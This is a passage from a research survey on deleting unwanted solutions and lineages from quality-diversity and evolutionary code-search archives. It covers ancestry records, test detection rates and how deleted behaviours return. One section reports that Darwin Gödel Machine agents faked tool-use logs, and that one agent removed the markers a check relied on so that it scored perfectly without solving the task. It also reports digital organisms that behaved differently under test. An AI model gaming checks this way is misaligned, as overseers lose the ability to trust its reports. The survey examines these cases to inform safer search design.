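Chen's sequential policy resembles the greedy version, so the two results support different conclusions. Part of the reason may be how the searches handled noise. A greedy search that selects by raw score can get stuck on an agent that scored well by luck, while an archive lets the search continue from other agents. Sequential editing in Loreley reduced this risk by ranking versions by the lower end of their interval. The systems also had different amounts of room to improve, since the coding agents more than doubled their scores and the compression library gained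 about 1%. A self-modifying agent that improves also becomes better at making further changes, which does not happen when a compression library gets faster. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

All these comparisons are also limited because they measure how good the final solution is, whereas a developer considering deletion wants to know what kind of solution the search finds. In Loreley, the best sequential result also made decompression 7.9% faster, while the best archive result left it almost unchanged. That is one example from each policy, but it shows that two searches can make similar progress on the main goal and produce quite different programs.

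### Blocking harmful steps as they appear

The nearest known experiment on removing stepping stones comes from digital evolution. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In some populations they blocked any mutation that lowered an organism's fitness as soon as it arose, but they allowed such mutations in the control populations.

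Over the long run, the control populations reached significantly higher fitness. Some of the harmful mutations had served as stepping stones, because a later mutation combined with them to produce an advantage that neither gave alone. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate was much higher or lower.

This is better evidence than an ancestry record because it compares evolution with and without the steps in question. It shows that removing every solution that looks worse at birth can hold a search back. Most harmful mutations presumably led to nothing useful, but blocking all of them also blocked the few that did.

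The experiment differs from targeted deletion. Covert and colleagues applied their rule to every harmful mutation throughout the run, while a developer would usually delete one lineage at one time. They chose what to block by its immediate effect on fitness, not by where it might lead. They measured how well the populations adapted, so the results don't show whether blocking a particular path keeps a particular behaviour from evolving.

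### Measuring a solution's potential

A developer would like to know how likely a solution is to have a descendant of a given quality. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical factors in the performance of novelty search*, call this the descendant fitness probability and use it to study why some behaviour descriptors help novelty search more than others. It captures a solution's potential, whereas an ordinary fitness score covers only what the solution does now. But they argue that nobody can compute it in practice.

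The probability that a solution will lead somewhere is hard to know in advance, partly because the solution has so many possible descendants. If it has 200 possible mutants, and each of those has 200 more, there are about 10²³ different lines of descent after ten generations. The probability also depends on which offspring survive, which depends on what else is in the archive. A solution that would found a successful lineage in an empty archive may leave no descendants in a crowded one. Its potential can therefore change when the rest of the archive changes, including when a developer deletes another solution.

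Sampling avoids enumerating every line of descent. A developer could save a copy of the search, continue it many times, and count how often the solution's descendants reach a given quality or show an unwanted behaviour. This works when evaluations are cheap, but a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Ten continuations of that length would cost roughly $220,000. If none of them produced the unwanted behaviour, the chance of it appearing in a continuation could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

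*Hyperagents* includes a measure of potential that takes less compute. It lets an agent generate up to 50 new agents, keeping the agent that makes the changes fixed, and records how much the best of them improves on the starting point. For grading mathematical proofs, the original agent's median improvement over five repeats was zero.

Zhang and colleagues then took agents from earlier runs on other tasks and tried them on proof grading. They picked the agents whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit for later improvements. These agents produced substantial improvements, while agents picked the same way from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the earlier tasks produced little or none.

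A solution's track record can sometimes predict its potential, though the same selection rule worked for one system and failed for the other. A new solution can't be judged this way because it has no descendants yet. A track record also predicts only how much later agents will improve, and doesn't show what they will do. A developer worried about one behaviour could instead count how often it appeared among past descendants, but no published test shows how well that count predicts whether the behaviour will appear again.

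Predictors that can be computed before a solution has any descendants are less promising. In the experiments on fixed-size archives, lineage depth was only moderately associated with survival, which is much easier to predict than what a descendant will do. Current scores can also mislead for trivial reasons. The first agent in *Hyperagents* scored zero on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, yet every later agent descended from it.

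### What this means for choosing deletions

A developer who deletes solutions because of where they might lead could delete one that would have had valuable descendants, as the slow pathspec edit did, or keep one that looks harmless but later leads to the behaviour the developer wanted to prevent. Both mistakes depend on descendants that do not exist yet, so a score or descriptor recorded today is weak evidence about either.

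Wanted and unwanted descendants can share an ancestor. Mouret and Clune's four elites ended up in different parts of the map but came from one random network. If one of the four had been unwanted, deleting that network at the start would also have removed the lineages of the other three. Deleting a later ancestor would spare more of them, but the developer would have to know in advance where the lineages would separate.

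Waiting to delete a solution gives the developer more evidence about its lineage but makes the deletion less effective. In Loreley, some final descendants appeared only three attempts after the ancestor, and others appeared 42 attempts after it. By the time the developer sees an unwanted descendant, the lineage may already have produced others, and deleting the original ancestor would leave them all in the archive.

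## Finding everything that belongs to an unwanted lineage

To remove a lineage, a developer has to decide which solutions belong to it and then find them all. Searching by ancestry can find different solutions than testing for the unwanted trait, because some descendants lose the trait and some solutions acquire it without descending from the lineage.

### Four scopes of deletion

Suppose a language model writes programs for an archive that can hold several solutions per cell. Program P is the first with an unwanted trait, such as deleting files it did not create. P shares its cell with Q, an unrelated program without the trait. P's child, R, also has the trait. R's child, S, lacks it because an edit happened to remove it.

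The archive also contains U, which is unrelated to P and lacks the trait. The model edited U twice with P in its prompt as an example. The first time, it copied the trait from P and produced T, whose child V also has the trait. The second time, it used nothing from P and produced W, which lacks the trait. So P, R, T and V carry the trait, and Q, S, U and W do not.

| What the developer deletes | Carriers that survive | Clean programs that survive |
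|---|---|---|
| P alone | R, T, V | Q, S, U, W |
| Everything in P's cell | R, T, V | S, U, W |
| P and its descendants by parent links | T, V | Q, U, W |
| P and everything it may have influenced | none | Q, U |

In basic MAP-Elites, deleting P would be the same as emptying its cell. If T had come from a crossover of U and P, parent links would lead to T only if the record listed both parents. The widest deletion removes every carrier of the trait here because they all inherited it from P, but it also removes S and W, which are harmless.

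### Parents and examples in Loreley

Loreley, which evolves whole code repositories, records two kinds of influence separately. Chen explains that a parent link records which version the model edited, and inspiration links record which other versions it had as context.

Chen followed both parent and inspiration links back from the winners of the seven archive runs. The resulting family graphs contained 49 versions that later attempts used even though they were not the best when they entered the archive. Of these, 13 served only as parents, 18 only as inspirations and 18 as both. A developer who traced only parent links would have found no descendants for the 18 versions that served only as inspirations.

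An inspiration link shows only that the model was shown a version, but a cautious developer might treat every such link as influence. The number of suspect versions then grows quickly. Loreley's archives held between 11 and 17 versions at the end of these runs. If an archive holds 14 versions, two of them suspect, and the system draws a parent and two inspirations at random, the next version has a 14% chance of having a suspect parent but a 40% chance of having at least one suspect among its three sources. That chance rises as more suspect versions enter the archive, and eventually almost every version could be suspect. Loreley tends to draw inspirations from cells near the parent, which might slow the spread.

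A version can also influence the search without either kind of link. Loreley gives the model a summary of the parent's history, so a version that has left the archive can still affect edits to its descendants. Loreley also calculates the grid's axes from a history of past versions that is much longer than the archive, and deleting a version only from the archive would leave it in that history.

### What ancestry records can and cannot show

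Recording parentage takes little memory. *Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodruigez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) describes a software library that records the parent of each solution as the search creates it. Tracking a population of 100,000 over about 40 generations used at most 296 mebibytes of memory.

To save memory, Phylotrack drops extinct branches from the record unless the user turns this off. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) recommends such pruning because an unpruned record grows with population size times the number of generations. Pruning doesn't affect a search for living descendants, since it removes only branches without any. But it can erase a route of influence. If P had served as the example for T and then died out without offspring, a pruned record would no longer contain P. Deleting a whole lineage would also make it extinct, so Phylotrack would drop its record, which the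 developer might need if the trait came back.

Phylotrack stores one parent per solution, so it cannot handle crossover unless the developer tracks each gene separately. Crossover also makes descent less informative, because a solution can have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back. In a small population, most solutions may soon descend from most of the early ones that left any descendants. Tracking only the genes behind the trait would narrow the search if the developer knows which genes those are.

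Missing parent links cause more trouble in longer lineages. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) warns that exact tracking is vulnerable to data loss. If 1% of parent links are missing at random, a descendant 20 generations below the founder has an 18% chance of being cut off from it in the record. Very large experiments sometimes estimate ancestry instead. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) describes a method, inspired by DNA barcodes, that identifies close relatives by the marks they share. The method is mainly for reproduction without crossover, and an estimate can leave doubt about whether solutions at the edge of the lineage belong to it.

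Searches that use language models need fuller records, and some keep them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) presents a dataset of search histories that includes prompts and retrieved context as well as parentage. It also notes that systems differ in which parts of the search they log, so a developer may find out too late that the examples weren't stored. The system in *EvoGit* (2025) saves every change as a permanent entry in Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of code, so a developer can find the exact edit that introduced a trait.

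### Carriers in unrelated cells

Without good records, a developer can find carriers by searching the cells around P only if the behaviour descriptor reflects the trait. Suppose an archive sorts robot controllers by where the robot stops, and the unwanted trait is a jerky movement that wears out the motors. A robot can reach any position with jerky movements, so carriers may sit anywhere on the map, next to smooth controllers that finish in almost the same place. Emptying one region would delete some controllers of both kinds and leave every carrier outside it.

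Carriers may also be far apart in the archive because good solutions tend to resemble each other genetically. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades (2018) argues that elites in very different cells are likely to share features, much as species in different niches share a large part of their genomes. The paper introduces a mutation operator that uses these similarities to speed up MAP-Elites. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) explains that the operator makes the smallest changes to the genes that vary least among the elites. If an unwanted trait depends on such genes, the operator would tend to preserve it in the offspring, whichever cells they land in.

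A trait that raises quality is especially likely to be widespread, because solutions with it beat the others in their cells. Deleting every solution with the trait could remove many of the best solutions in the archive. The benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for avoiding unwanted niches assumes an easier case, in which the developer can list in advance the niches to avoid.

### How many carriers a test misses

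If neither ancestry nor position identifies the solutions with the unwanted trait, the developer has to test every solution. Suppose 40 archived solutions have the trait and the test detects each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance of detecting all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average the test misses two. For a 95% chance of detecting all 40, the test would have to detect each one with probability of about 0.9987.

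If the test's errors are random, running it twice helps, because a carrier survives only if both runs miss it. This raises the detection rate to 0.9975 and the chance of catching all 40 carriers to about 90%. But if the test misses a carrier because of how that carrier works, a second run will probably miss it too.

Deleting everything the test flags also removes some clean solutions. In an archive of 1,000 solutions, 960 are clean. If the test wrongly flags 5% of those, a single pass deletes 48 clean solutions and 38 carriers on average. Running the test twice and deleting whatever it flags either time would raise the number of clean solutions lost to about 94.

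### Deletion favours the carriers that a test misses

The carriers that survive a purge are likely to be harder to detect than those it removed. Suppose the test always catches 36 of the 40 carriers but catches each of the other four half the time. On average, it catches 95% of the carriers and misses two, both from the group of four. If their offspring are equally hard to detect and the number of carriers grows back to 40, the same test will catch only about 20 of them, or 50%.

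*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates, and he wanted to prevent them from also evolving faster replication. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

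Replication rates stayed level at first but later rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Fast replicators therefore passed the test and went back into the population.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This slowed the problem but did not end it, because organisms evolved to use their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, so a fast replicator could pass the test by luck. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting in real time any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

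The case is an anecdote without reported counts, and the system deleted new mutants rather than archived solutions. The same thing could still happen in any search with inherited variation and a test that misses some of what it should detect. The final fix also supports deletion as a method, since it worked after Ofria measured the trait where it mattered and compared each organism with its own ancestors.

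When a language model writes the offspring, one edit can defeat a check, as Zhang and colleagues found in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model behind their coding agents sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool, such as a program that runs tests. They ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could evolve agents that prevented this, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 with an automatic check of its logs on three coding tasks.

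One agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem. After only two modifications in its lineage, it had removed the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The second-best agent scored 1.67 and had made real progress, so a developer who kept only agents with perfect scores would have deleted the better one.

Zhang and colleagues hid the check's code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. They report that agents still gamed the check, but less often than when they could see the code. The experiment rewarded high scores instead of deleting carriers, but both approaches favour agents that appear clean when checked. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, says in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers caught the gaming because the archive kept a traceable record of every change, and that preventing such attempts will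 take more work. The record only helps if somebody examines it, which takes longer as the archive grows.

### When a thorough purge is feasible

Small archives make a thorough purge much easier. A developer could read all 11 to 17 versions in one of Loreley's final archives. If three of them carried an unwanted trait, a test with a detection rate of 0.95 would catch all three 86% of the time, and a careful reading of the rest might find any that it missed. Parent and inspiration links would show where to look first. Recalculating the axes would not bring a deleted version back, because Loreley rebuilds the archive only from versions that are still in it.

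Some traits are also easy to test reliably. A computer can calculate the percentage of bone in one of Mouret and Clune's soft robots from its design alone, so the robot has no opportunity to behave differently under test. When a trait appears only in behaviour, Ofria's experience suggests measuring it in the search's normal environment instead of a separate one.

A developer who has saved earlier copies of the archive doesn't have to identify carriers one by one. Zhang and colleagues kept a complete record of code changes and evaluations, partly so they could roll the system back. In the example with P, restoring a copy from just before P appeared would remove every program that P could have influenced, even if nobody had recorded the link.

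The earlier the trait arose, the more agents a rollback can lose. In a run of 80 iterations that adds at most one agent per iteration, going back to iteration 75 loses no more than five agents, while going back to iteration 10 could lose 70. The developer also has to know when the trait first appeared, because restoring a copy saved after that point would bring the trait back. Even with the right copy, the search might produce the trait again from a program unrelated to P.

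## How a search returns to a deleted region

Deleting all solutions with an unwanted behaviour does not change the algorithm that produced them. Whether the behaviour returns depends on how often the surviving solutions produce offspring that show it and on how much longer the search runs.

### The chance that a region stays empty

Suppose each offspring lands in the emptied region with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the region is still empty after n offspring is:

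$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

With p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the chance that the region stays empty is about 0.00005, so a return is almost certain. If deletion cuts p to 0.00001, that chance rises to about 0.90 for 10,000 offspring, but it falls back to about 0.00005 after a million. Making p a hundred times smaller makes the average wait a hundred times longer. Whether that is long enough depends on how many offspring the search has yet to produce.

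The value of p also changes during the run. Each solution in the archive adds to p the chance that the algorithm picks it as a parent, multiplied by the chance that its offspring lands in the region. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 elites, all equally likely to be picked. Ten of them border on the region, and one in ten of their offspring lands there, so together they add 10 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.001. Suppose the other elites together add only 0.00001. If the developer deletes the ten along with the region, p falls from about 0.001 to about 0.00001.

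But the ten border cells are now empty too, and each one that refills adds about 0.0001 to p, so the first refill makes p eleven times as large. If all ten are full again after 2,000 offspring, the chance that the region is still empty after 10,000 is about 0.0003 instead of 0.90.

Selection can raise p further, since novelty search favours solutions near the gap and MAP-Elites lets weaker newcomers fill the border cells.

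A period without returns after a deletion is weak evidence that the deletion worked. If 10,000 offspring have all missed the region, p, the chance that a single offspring lands there, could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the next 10,000 offspring would reach it.

### When return is certain in principle

Many mutation operators have some chance of turning any solution into any other. If that chance never falls below some positive number ε, each offspring has at least a chance ε of restoring a deleted solution, whatever else the archive holds. The chance that none of n offspring restores it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In a search that never stops, deletion can therefore only delay the solution's return.

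The guarantee is of little use for predicting a real run, because the chance of recreating a deleted solution in one mutation can be tiny. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* studies solutions that are strings of bits. A common setting flips each bit of an n-bit string with probability 1/n, so the least likely mutation, which flips every bit, has probability (1/n)ⁿ. For 100 bits this is 10⁻²⁰⁰. For genomes made of real numbers, Gaussian noise can also reach any region of positive size, but the guarantee requires the genomes to stay within fixed bounds. Otherwise the survivors could drift ever farther from the deleted region, and the chance of returning to it could shrink toward zero.

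Some operators cannot return to every deleted region. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* points out that crossover that copies each gene from one of two parents cannot explore beyond the genetic material already in the archive, and combines it with mutation for this reason. If a deleted lineage had the only copy of some gene value, crossover alone would never bring it back, but mutation could. A developer could prevent this by removing mutation, but the search would then lose every other solution that needs a new gene value.

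### How long a cell takes to refill

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* bounds how long MAP-Elites takes to fill an archive that sorts bit strings of length n by how many ones they contain. With one cell for each possible count, the expected number of offspring needed to fill every cell is at most proportional to n² log n, whatever the fitness function and wherever the search starts. The proof requires only one filled cell at the start, so the same bound applies to an archive that has just lost the solutions in some or even most of its cells.

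For strings of 100 bits there are 101 cells. The algorithm's rules then give these average waits after a deletion from a full archive:

| What the developer deletes | Wait for the return of | Average number of offspring |
|---|---|---:|
| Cell with 50 ones | any string with 50 ones | under 270 |
| Cell with no ones | the string with no ones | about 27,000 |
| Ten cells with 0 to 9 ones | the string with no ones | at most 80,000 |

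The middle cell refills quickly because it has neighbours on both sides, and about half of all single-bit changes to their elites lead into it. The string with no ones has a single neighbour, and only one of that neighbour's 100 bits can be flipped to reach it. Deleting ten cells instead of one at most triples the wait, because the last step takes longest in either case. The nearest of the ten refills after about 2,500 offspring on average, and the others follow in turn.

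Wider cells can take far longer to refill. Suppose the strings have 99 bits and each cell covers five counts, so the first cell holds strings with 0 to 4 ones and the second holds those with 5 to 9. If fitness is the number of ones, the second cell's best possible elite has nine. A mutation must flip at least five of them at once to reach the first cell, which takes about 3.7 billion offspring on average. If fitness instead rewards having few ones, the second cell's best possible elite has five, and flipping one of them is enough, which takes about 1,000 offspring on average.

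The two cases have the same grid and mutation operator and differ only in the position of the neighbouring elite. A deleted region should therefore stay empty longer where selection for quality moves the surrounding elites away from it. The time the search originally took to reach the region is a rough estimate of how long it will stay empty. This is often an overestimate, because the remaining solutions may already include most of the steps towards the region.

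A refilled cell may contain a different solution from the one the developer deleted. For example, about 10²⁹ different strings could fill a cell for 100-bit strings with exactly 50 ones. The search refills this cell within a few hundred offspring, but if only one of those strings has the unwanted behaviour and fitness doesn't help locate it, finding that string again can take exponentially long.

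The wait could be shorter if a neighbouring cell holds a string that differs from the deleted one by a single bit. The search would then return after about 27,000 offspring on average, provided that string stays in place. But this version of MAP-Elites lets an equally good newcomer replace an elite, so a newcomer would probably replace the neighbouring string by chance much sooner.

The search may also find a solution nearly as good as the one deleted. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* considers the problem of choosing at most r items from n, where each item adds less value the more items have already been chosen. Finding the best choice is hard in general, but the paper proves that MAP-Elites finds one with at least 63% of the best value in expected time that grows no faster than n²(log n + r). It proves a similar result for set cover, where MAP-Elites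 finds a solution at most ln m + 1 times as heavy as the lightest, and m is the number of elements to cover. If a weaker version of the unwanted behaviour would also do harm, these results better indicate how soon harmful behaviour could return.

### Rebuilding a deleted solution from its relatives

Crossover can return to an emptied cell in one step when other cells hold the parts of the solution the developer deleted. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) studies an unusually clear case, the search for the shortest route between every two nodes of a network. The map has one cell for each pair of start and destination nodes. Mutation adds or removes connections at the ends of a route, and crossover joins two routes if the first ends where the second begins.

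Suppose the map is complete and the developer deletes a shortest route made of 20 connections. The route passes through 19 nodes between its endpoints. Each node divides it into two parts, and each part is also a shortest route with its own cell. The search can rebuild the deleted route by joining any of these 19 pairs.

In a network of 100 nodes, rebuilding a deleted route takes about 5 million crossovers on average if the algorithm picks both parents at random. The average falls to about 51,000 if it always picks a second route that starts where the first one ends. To block every pair of routes that can rebuild the deleted one, the developer would have to delete at least one route from each pair, and even shorter routes could rebuild many of these.

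Crossover also speeds up the whole search. Dang and colleagues show that mutation alone takes worst-case time proportional to n⁴ to find all the shortest routes in a network of n nodes. Crossover with matched parents reduces this to n³ log n.

A route with only two connections is harder to recover by crossover because only one pair of shorter routes can form it. Dang and colleagues use the (1 − p)ⁿ argument to show how long a cell can lack its best solution when that solution is such a route. In a 501-node network they constructed, each of 100 such cells has at least a 40% chance of still lacking its shortest route after 23 million offspring, even with matched parents. That is about 92 offspring for every cell in the map.

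Crossover works particularly well for shortest routes because any part of a shortest route is also a shortest route. But combining half of one robot's walking controller with half of another's may produce a controller that can't make a robot walk. Whether crossover can rebuild a deleted controller depends on how much the remaining controllers have in common with it.

Vassiliades and Mouret suspected that the best solutions for every cell, the elites, lie in a small part of the space of genomes, which they called the "elite hypervolume". They measured the elites' spread and similarity at intervals during MAP-Elites runs. Spread is the average distance from each elite's genome to its nearest neighbour's. Similarity is higher the closer together all the elites are on average.

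Vassiliades and Mouret used three problems: a mathematical test function with 100 variables, a robot arm with 12 joints, and a six-legged robot whose controller has 36 parameters. The elites' spread fell over time in all three. Their similarity rose for the test function and the arm, so those elites were gathering in one part of the space, but it did not rise for the six-legged robot. Vassiliades and Mouret think that robot's elites had split into several clusters, each with its own common features.

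Their mutation operator makes use of these common features. It picks a parent xᵢ and a second elite xⱼ, and creates the offspring

$$x' = x_i + \sigma_1\,\mathcal{N}(0,I) + \sigma_2\,(x_j-x_i)\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The first random term adds a little independent noise to every gene. The second moves the offspring along the line through the two elites by a random amount that tends to grow with the distance between them. Vassiliades and Mouret set σ₁ to 0.01 and σ₂ to 0.2, with each gene scaled from 0 to 1.

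Suppose a developer deletes an arm configuration whose first gene was 0.3. Two neighbours survive, with first genes of 0.2 and 0.4, and both match the deleted solution on the other 11 genes. If the behaviour counts as restored when every gene is within 0.02 of its old value, about 1.5% of this pair's offspring would restore it. Ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every gene, the setting Vassiliades and Mouret used for comparison, would restore it about 1.5 times in ten billion, because it disturbs the 11 genes that were already right. Smaller noise would preserve those genes but hardly ever move the first gene far enough.

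The algorithm still has to pick that pair, which is unlikely in a large archive, but any other pair whose line passes close to the deleted genome would also work. The independent noise lets the operator move in every direction, and without it the operator could never change a gene on which all the survivors agree.

The results for the six-legged robot suggest that a deletion might last longer if the developer removes a whole cluster of elites, because the lines between the remaining elites may not pass near it. If the developer removes only a few members, the search can rebuild them from close relatives still in the archive. This follows from how the operator works, but Vassiliades and Mouret did not delete anything. In their runs with the six-legged robot, the operator still filled more cells than ordinary noise, 7,274 of 10,000 compared with about 6,700.

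*Discrete Gene Crossover* adds to this operator a step that copies stretches of genes from each parent. On three simulated walking tasks, with 20 runs each, the step raised the average QD-score by 4.6% on one task and 11.3% on another, with no clear difference on the third. Crossover helped most later in the runs, when the archive already held good combinations of genes to exchange. A developer is also more likely to have noticed an unwanted behaviour by then, so a deletion may well come when the search is best able to refill the deleted region.

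### Replaying evolution

Biologists ask whether evolution would produce the same outcomes if it ran again. *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) traces this question to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the tape of life and argued that unique past events influence what can happen later. If he is right, a behaviour that a developer deletes may never return, because the events that led to it would not happen again. If selection instead tends to reach the same outcomes from different starting points, the behaviour should return.

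*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) reviews laboratory replay experiments and finds that repeatable outcomes are common, at least when biologists define them broadly. For instance, separate populations often change the same genes without acquiring the same mutations. But as lineages accumulate differences, selection has less power to make them converge. In an archive, this would mean that a deleted behavior, such as a robot stopping in a certain corner, is likelier to return than the particular controller that produced it, and that close relatives of the deleted solution are the likeliest source.

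The disagreement among biologists is partly about what they study. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, whose title states its conclusion, defines contingency as a strong dependence of outcomes on starting conditions or later events. When contingency is strong, predicting an outcome would require complete knowledge of the constraints and opportunities in each situation, which a developer deciding what to delete is unlikely to have.

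Populations of digital organisms are a closer analogy to an archive. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami took populations that had already adapted to one environment, made several copies of each, and evolved the copies in new environments. The copies adapted quickly, but their history still significantly affected their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one.

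Deleting a solution does not change the environment, so the histories of the surviving solutions should matter a good deal. A deletion might have lasting effects because it changes which histories remain.

Wagenaar and Adami also found that populations soon lost the ability to perform computations that the new environment did not reward. This suggests that withdrawing the reward for a behaviour could prevent its return more reliably than removing the solutions that show it. Withdrawing the reward is difficult in basic MAP-Elites, because the archive keeps any solution that reaches an empty cell.

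The best-known case of a rare innovation comes from a long experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria live on glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which they originally could not use. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that only one of twelve populations evolved the ability to consume citrate. According to a journalistic account by Longreads (2014), this took about 31,500 generations, and the population then grew fivefold.

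The researchers had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so Zachary Blount could replay it. He thawed 72 samples from different periods in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. Four acquired the ability, all frozen after 30,500 generations, according to Longreads. Genetic analysis showed that several earlier mutations had helped make this possible.

The value of a deletion would therefore depend on which part of the lineage it removed. If a developer removed only the bacteria that consume citrate, relatives with the preparatory mutations could evolve the ability again, as the four samples did. If the developer also removed those relatives, the remaining bacteria would first have to evolve the preparatory mutations themselves. The other eleven populations are some evidence that this is unlikely.

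Suppose a behaviour needs a rare preparatory change, which appears in one in a million offspring, and then a second change, which appears in one in a thousand offspring of prepared solutions. If the developer deletes the behaviour but leaves prepared solutions that supply most of the parents, the behaviour returns after not much more than 1,000 offspring on average. If no prepared solution survives, the first change alone takes a million offspring on average. With 100,000 offspring left in the run, the behaviour would then have less than a 10% chance of returning, which may be low enough in practice.

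It is hard to know what to delete, because a preparatory change may have no visible effect at the time. A developer could restart the search from copies of the archive saved at different points in the run, as Blount did with frozen bacteria, and look for the point after which the behaviour returns easily. Ten restarts from each point would be too few. With the same 4-in-72 success rate, all ten restarts from a prepared stage would fail about 56% of the time, and the developer could easily conclude that the preparation had not yet happened.

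*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* shows how to separate the effects of history and chance in such a test. The study combined four natural strains of *E. coli* with four genetic variants of each, and evolved three copies of every combination in four environments, for a total of 192 populations. A corresponding experiment on deletion would continue several saved archives, each with and without the deletion, and repeat every continuation with several random seeds. This would extend the forked runs that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed.

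*Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* says that how reversible an evolutionary change is depends on how long ago it happened and how large it was. It also describes Dollo's law, a long-standing argument that a lost complex trait is very unlikely to return in exactly its old form. In the modern version, this is because the genes that produced the trait accumulate mutations once it is gone. Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution*, cite several exceptions, including lost structures that reappeared in natural populations.

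In a MAP-Elites archive, an elite's genome stays unchanged until another solution replaces it, even if the elite has no offspring for most of the run, so its genes do not decay in this way. Parts of a deleted solution can therefore remain available in its relatives as long as those relatives stay in the archive. If the archive has high turnover, these parts could disappear quickly.

### Memory outside the archive

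All these estimates of p assume that new solutions come from the archive and from random changes. When a language model writes the offspring, they can also come from what the model learned in training, which may include the technique that the developer deleted. If that technique is a common programming habit, such as deleting files to save space, the model could add it to the offspring of any parent. This is an inference from how such systems work, not a measured result.

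In the formula, the model would keep p above some minimum. If it introduces the behaviour in one edit out of 2,000, whichever program it starts from, the chance that the behaviour does not reappear within 10,000 edits is less than 1%. This holds even if the developer has deleted every relative of the original program.

Gurkan and colleagues found that language models tend to return to the same program skeletons. This makes such a floor plausible, though the finding concerns the form of the code and not its behaviour.

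The floor may also be close to zero. If the search reached an unusual program through a long series of edits, and nothing like it appeared in the training data, the model may be no more likely than random mutation to write it again. Deletion could then be more effective, and the program might never return, because the model's edits may tend towards more familiar programs. The same model could still bring back a familiar unwanted behaviour within hours.

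Traces of a deleted solution can also survive outside language models. If CMA-MAE's sampling distribution is still centred near the deleted solution, the next samples will fall around it. Some reinforcement-learning versions of MAP-Elites use a neural network that has learned to estimate reward from past experience, and this network may keep steering changes towards behaviour that scored well before the deletion. A developer could reset the distribution or retrain the network, but would lose what each contributes elsewhere in the search.

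Before deleting anything, a developer can estimate how often a language model would reintroduce an unwanted behaviour even after the whole lineage of programs that carry it was gone. The developer could give the model a varied set of programs unrelated to that lineage, ask for ordinary edits, and count how often the behaviour appears. A high count would quickly show that deletion is futile, but showing that it is safe takes many more edits. To be 95% confident that the model has less than a 5% chance of reintroducing the behaviour in the next 10,000 edits, the developer would need almost 600,000 test edits in which it never appears.

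## Deleting most of the archive at once

The best-known experiments on deletion partway through a search removed almost everything and chose the survivors at random. In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) tested whether repeated mass extinctions favour lineages that diversify quickly, first in an abstract model and then with simulated robots.

### An abstract model of extinction

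The abstract model has no measure of quality, and an organism inherits only a niche and an evolvability. The niche is a square on a 401 by 401 grid whose opposite edges join up. Evolvability here means the probability that the organism's offspring move to a neighbouring square. It starts at 0.025 and occasionally mutates by a small amount. Each organism has two offspring per generation, but a square supports only a limited number of organisms, and organisms from other squares cannot enter a full one.

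A run begins with one organism in the central square. More evolvable lineages spread faster and take more of the grid, so average evolvability rises at first. In the control runs, the rise stopped after about 2,000 generations, when every niche was full.

In the other runs, Lehman and Miikkulainen emptied all but five randomly chosen niches every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations, or at random intervals within that range. They ran each version 50 times. Average evolvability kept rising in all four extinction conditions and ended higher when extinctions were more frequent. In 20 further runs, milder extinctions had a smaller effect, but evolvability still finished significantly above the control.

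The explanation lies in how lineages survive a clearing. If a lineage holds a share q of the occupied niches, the chance that at least one of the five spared niches contains a member is about:

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

The chance that a lineage has a member in a spared niche is 5% if it holds 1% of the niches, 41% if it holds 10% and 97% if it holds half. A single clearing does not favour lineages that spread faster, because on average each lineage's share of the survivors equals its share before the clearing. When the survivors spread into the empty grid, the faster lineages take more niches and so are more likely to have a member in a spared niche next time, which is why repeated clearing selects for fast refilling.

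Clearing also removed the advantage of arriving first. In the control runs, organisms farther from the starting square were still more evolvable at the end (a correlation of 0.38), because fast spreaders had reached the distant niches first and nothing could displace them. With an extinction every 2,000 generations, this correlation almost disappeared.

### The same test with robots

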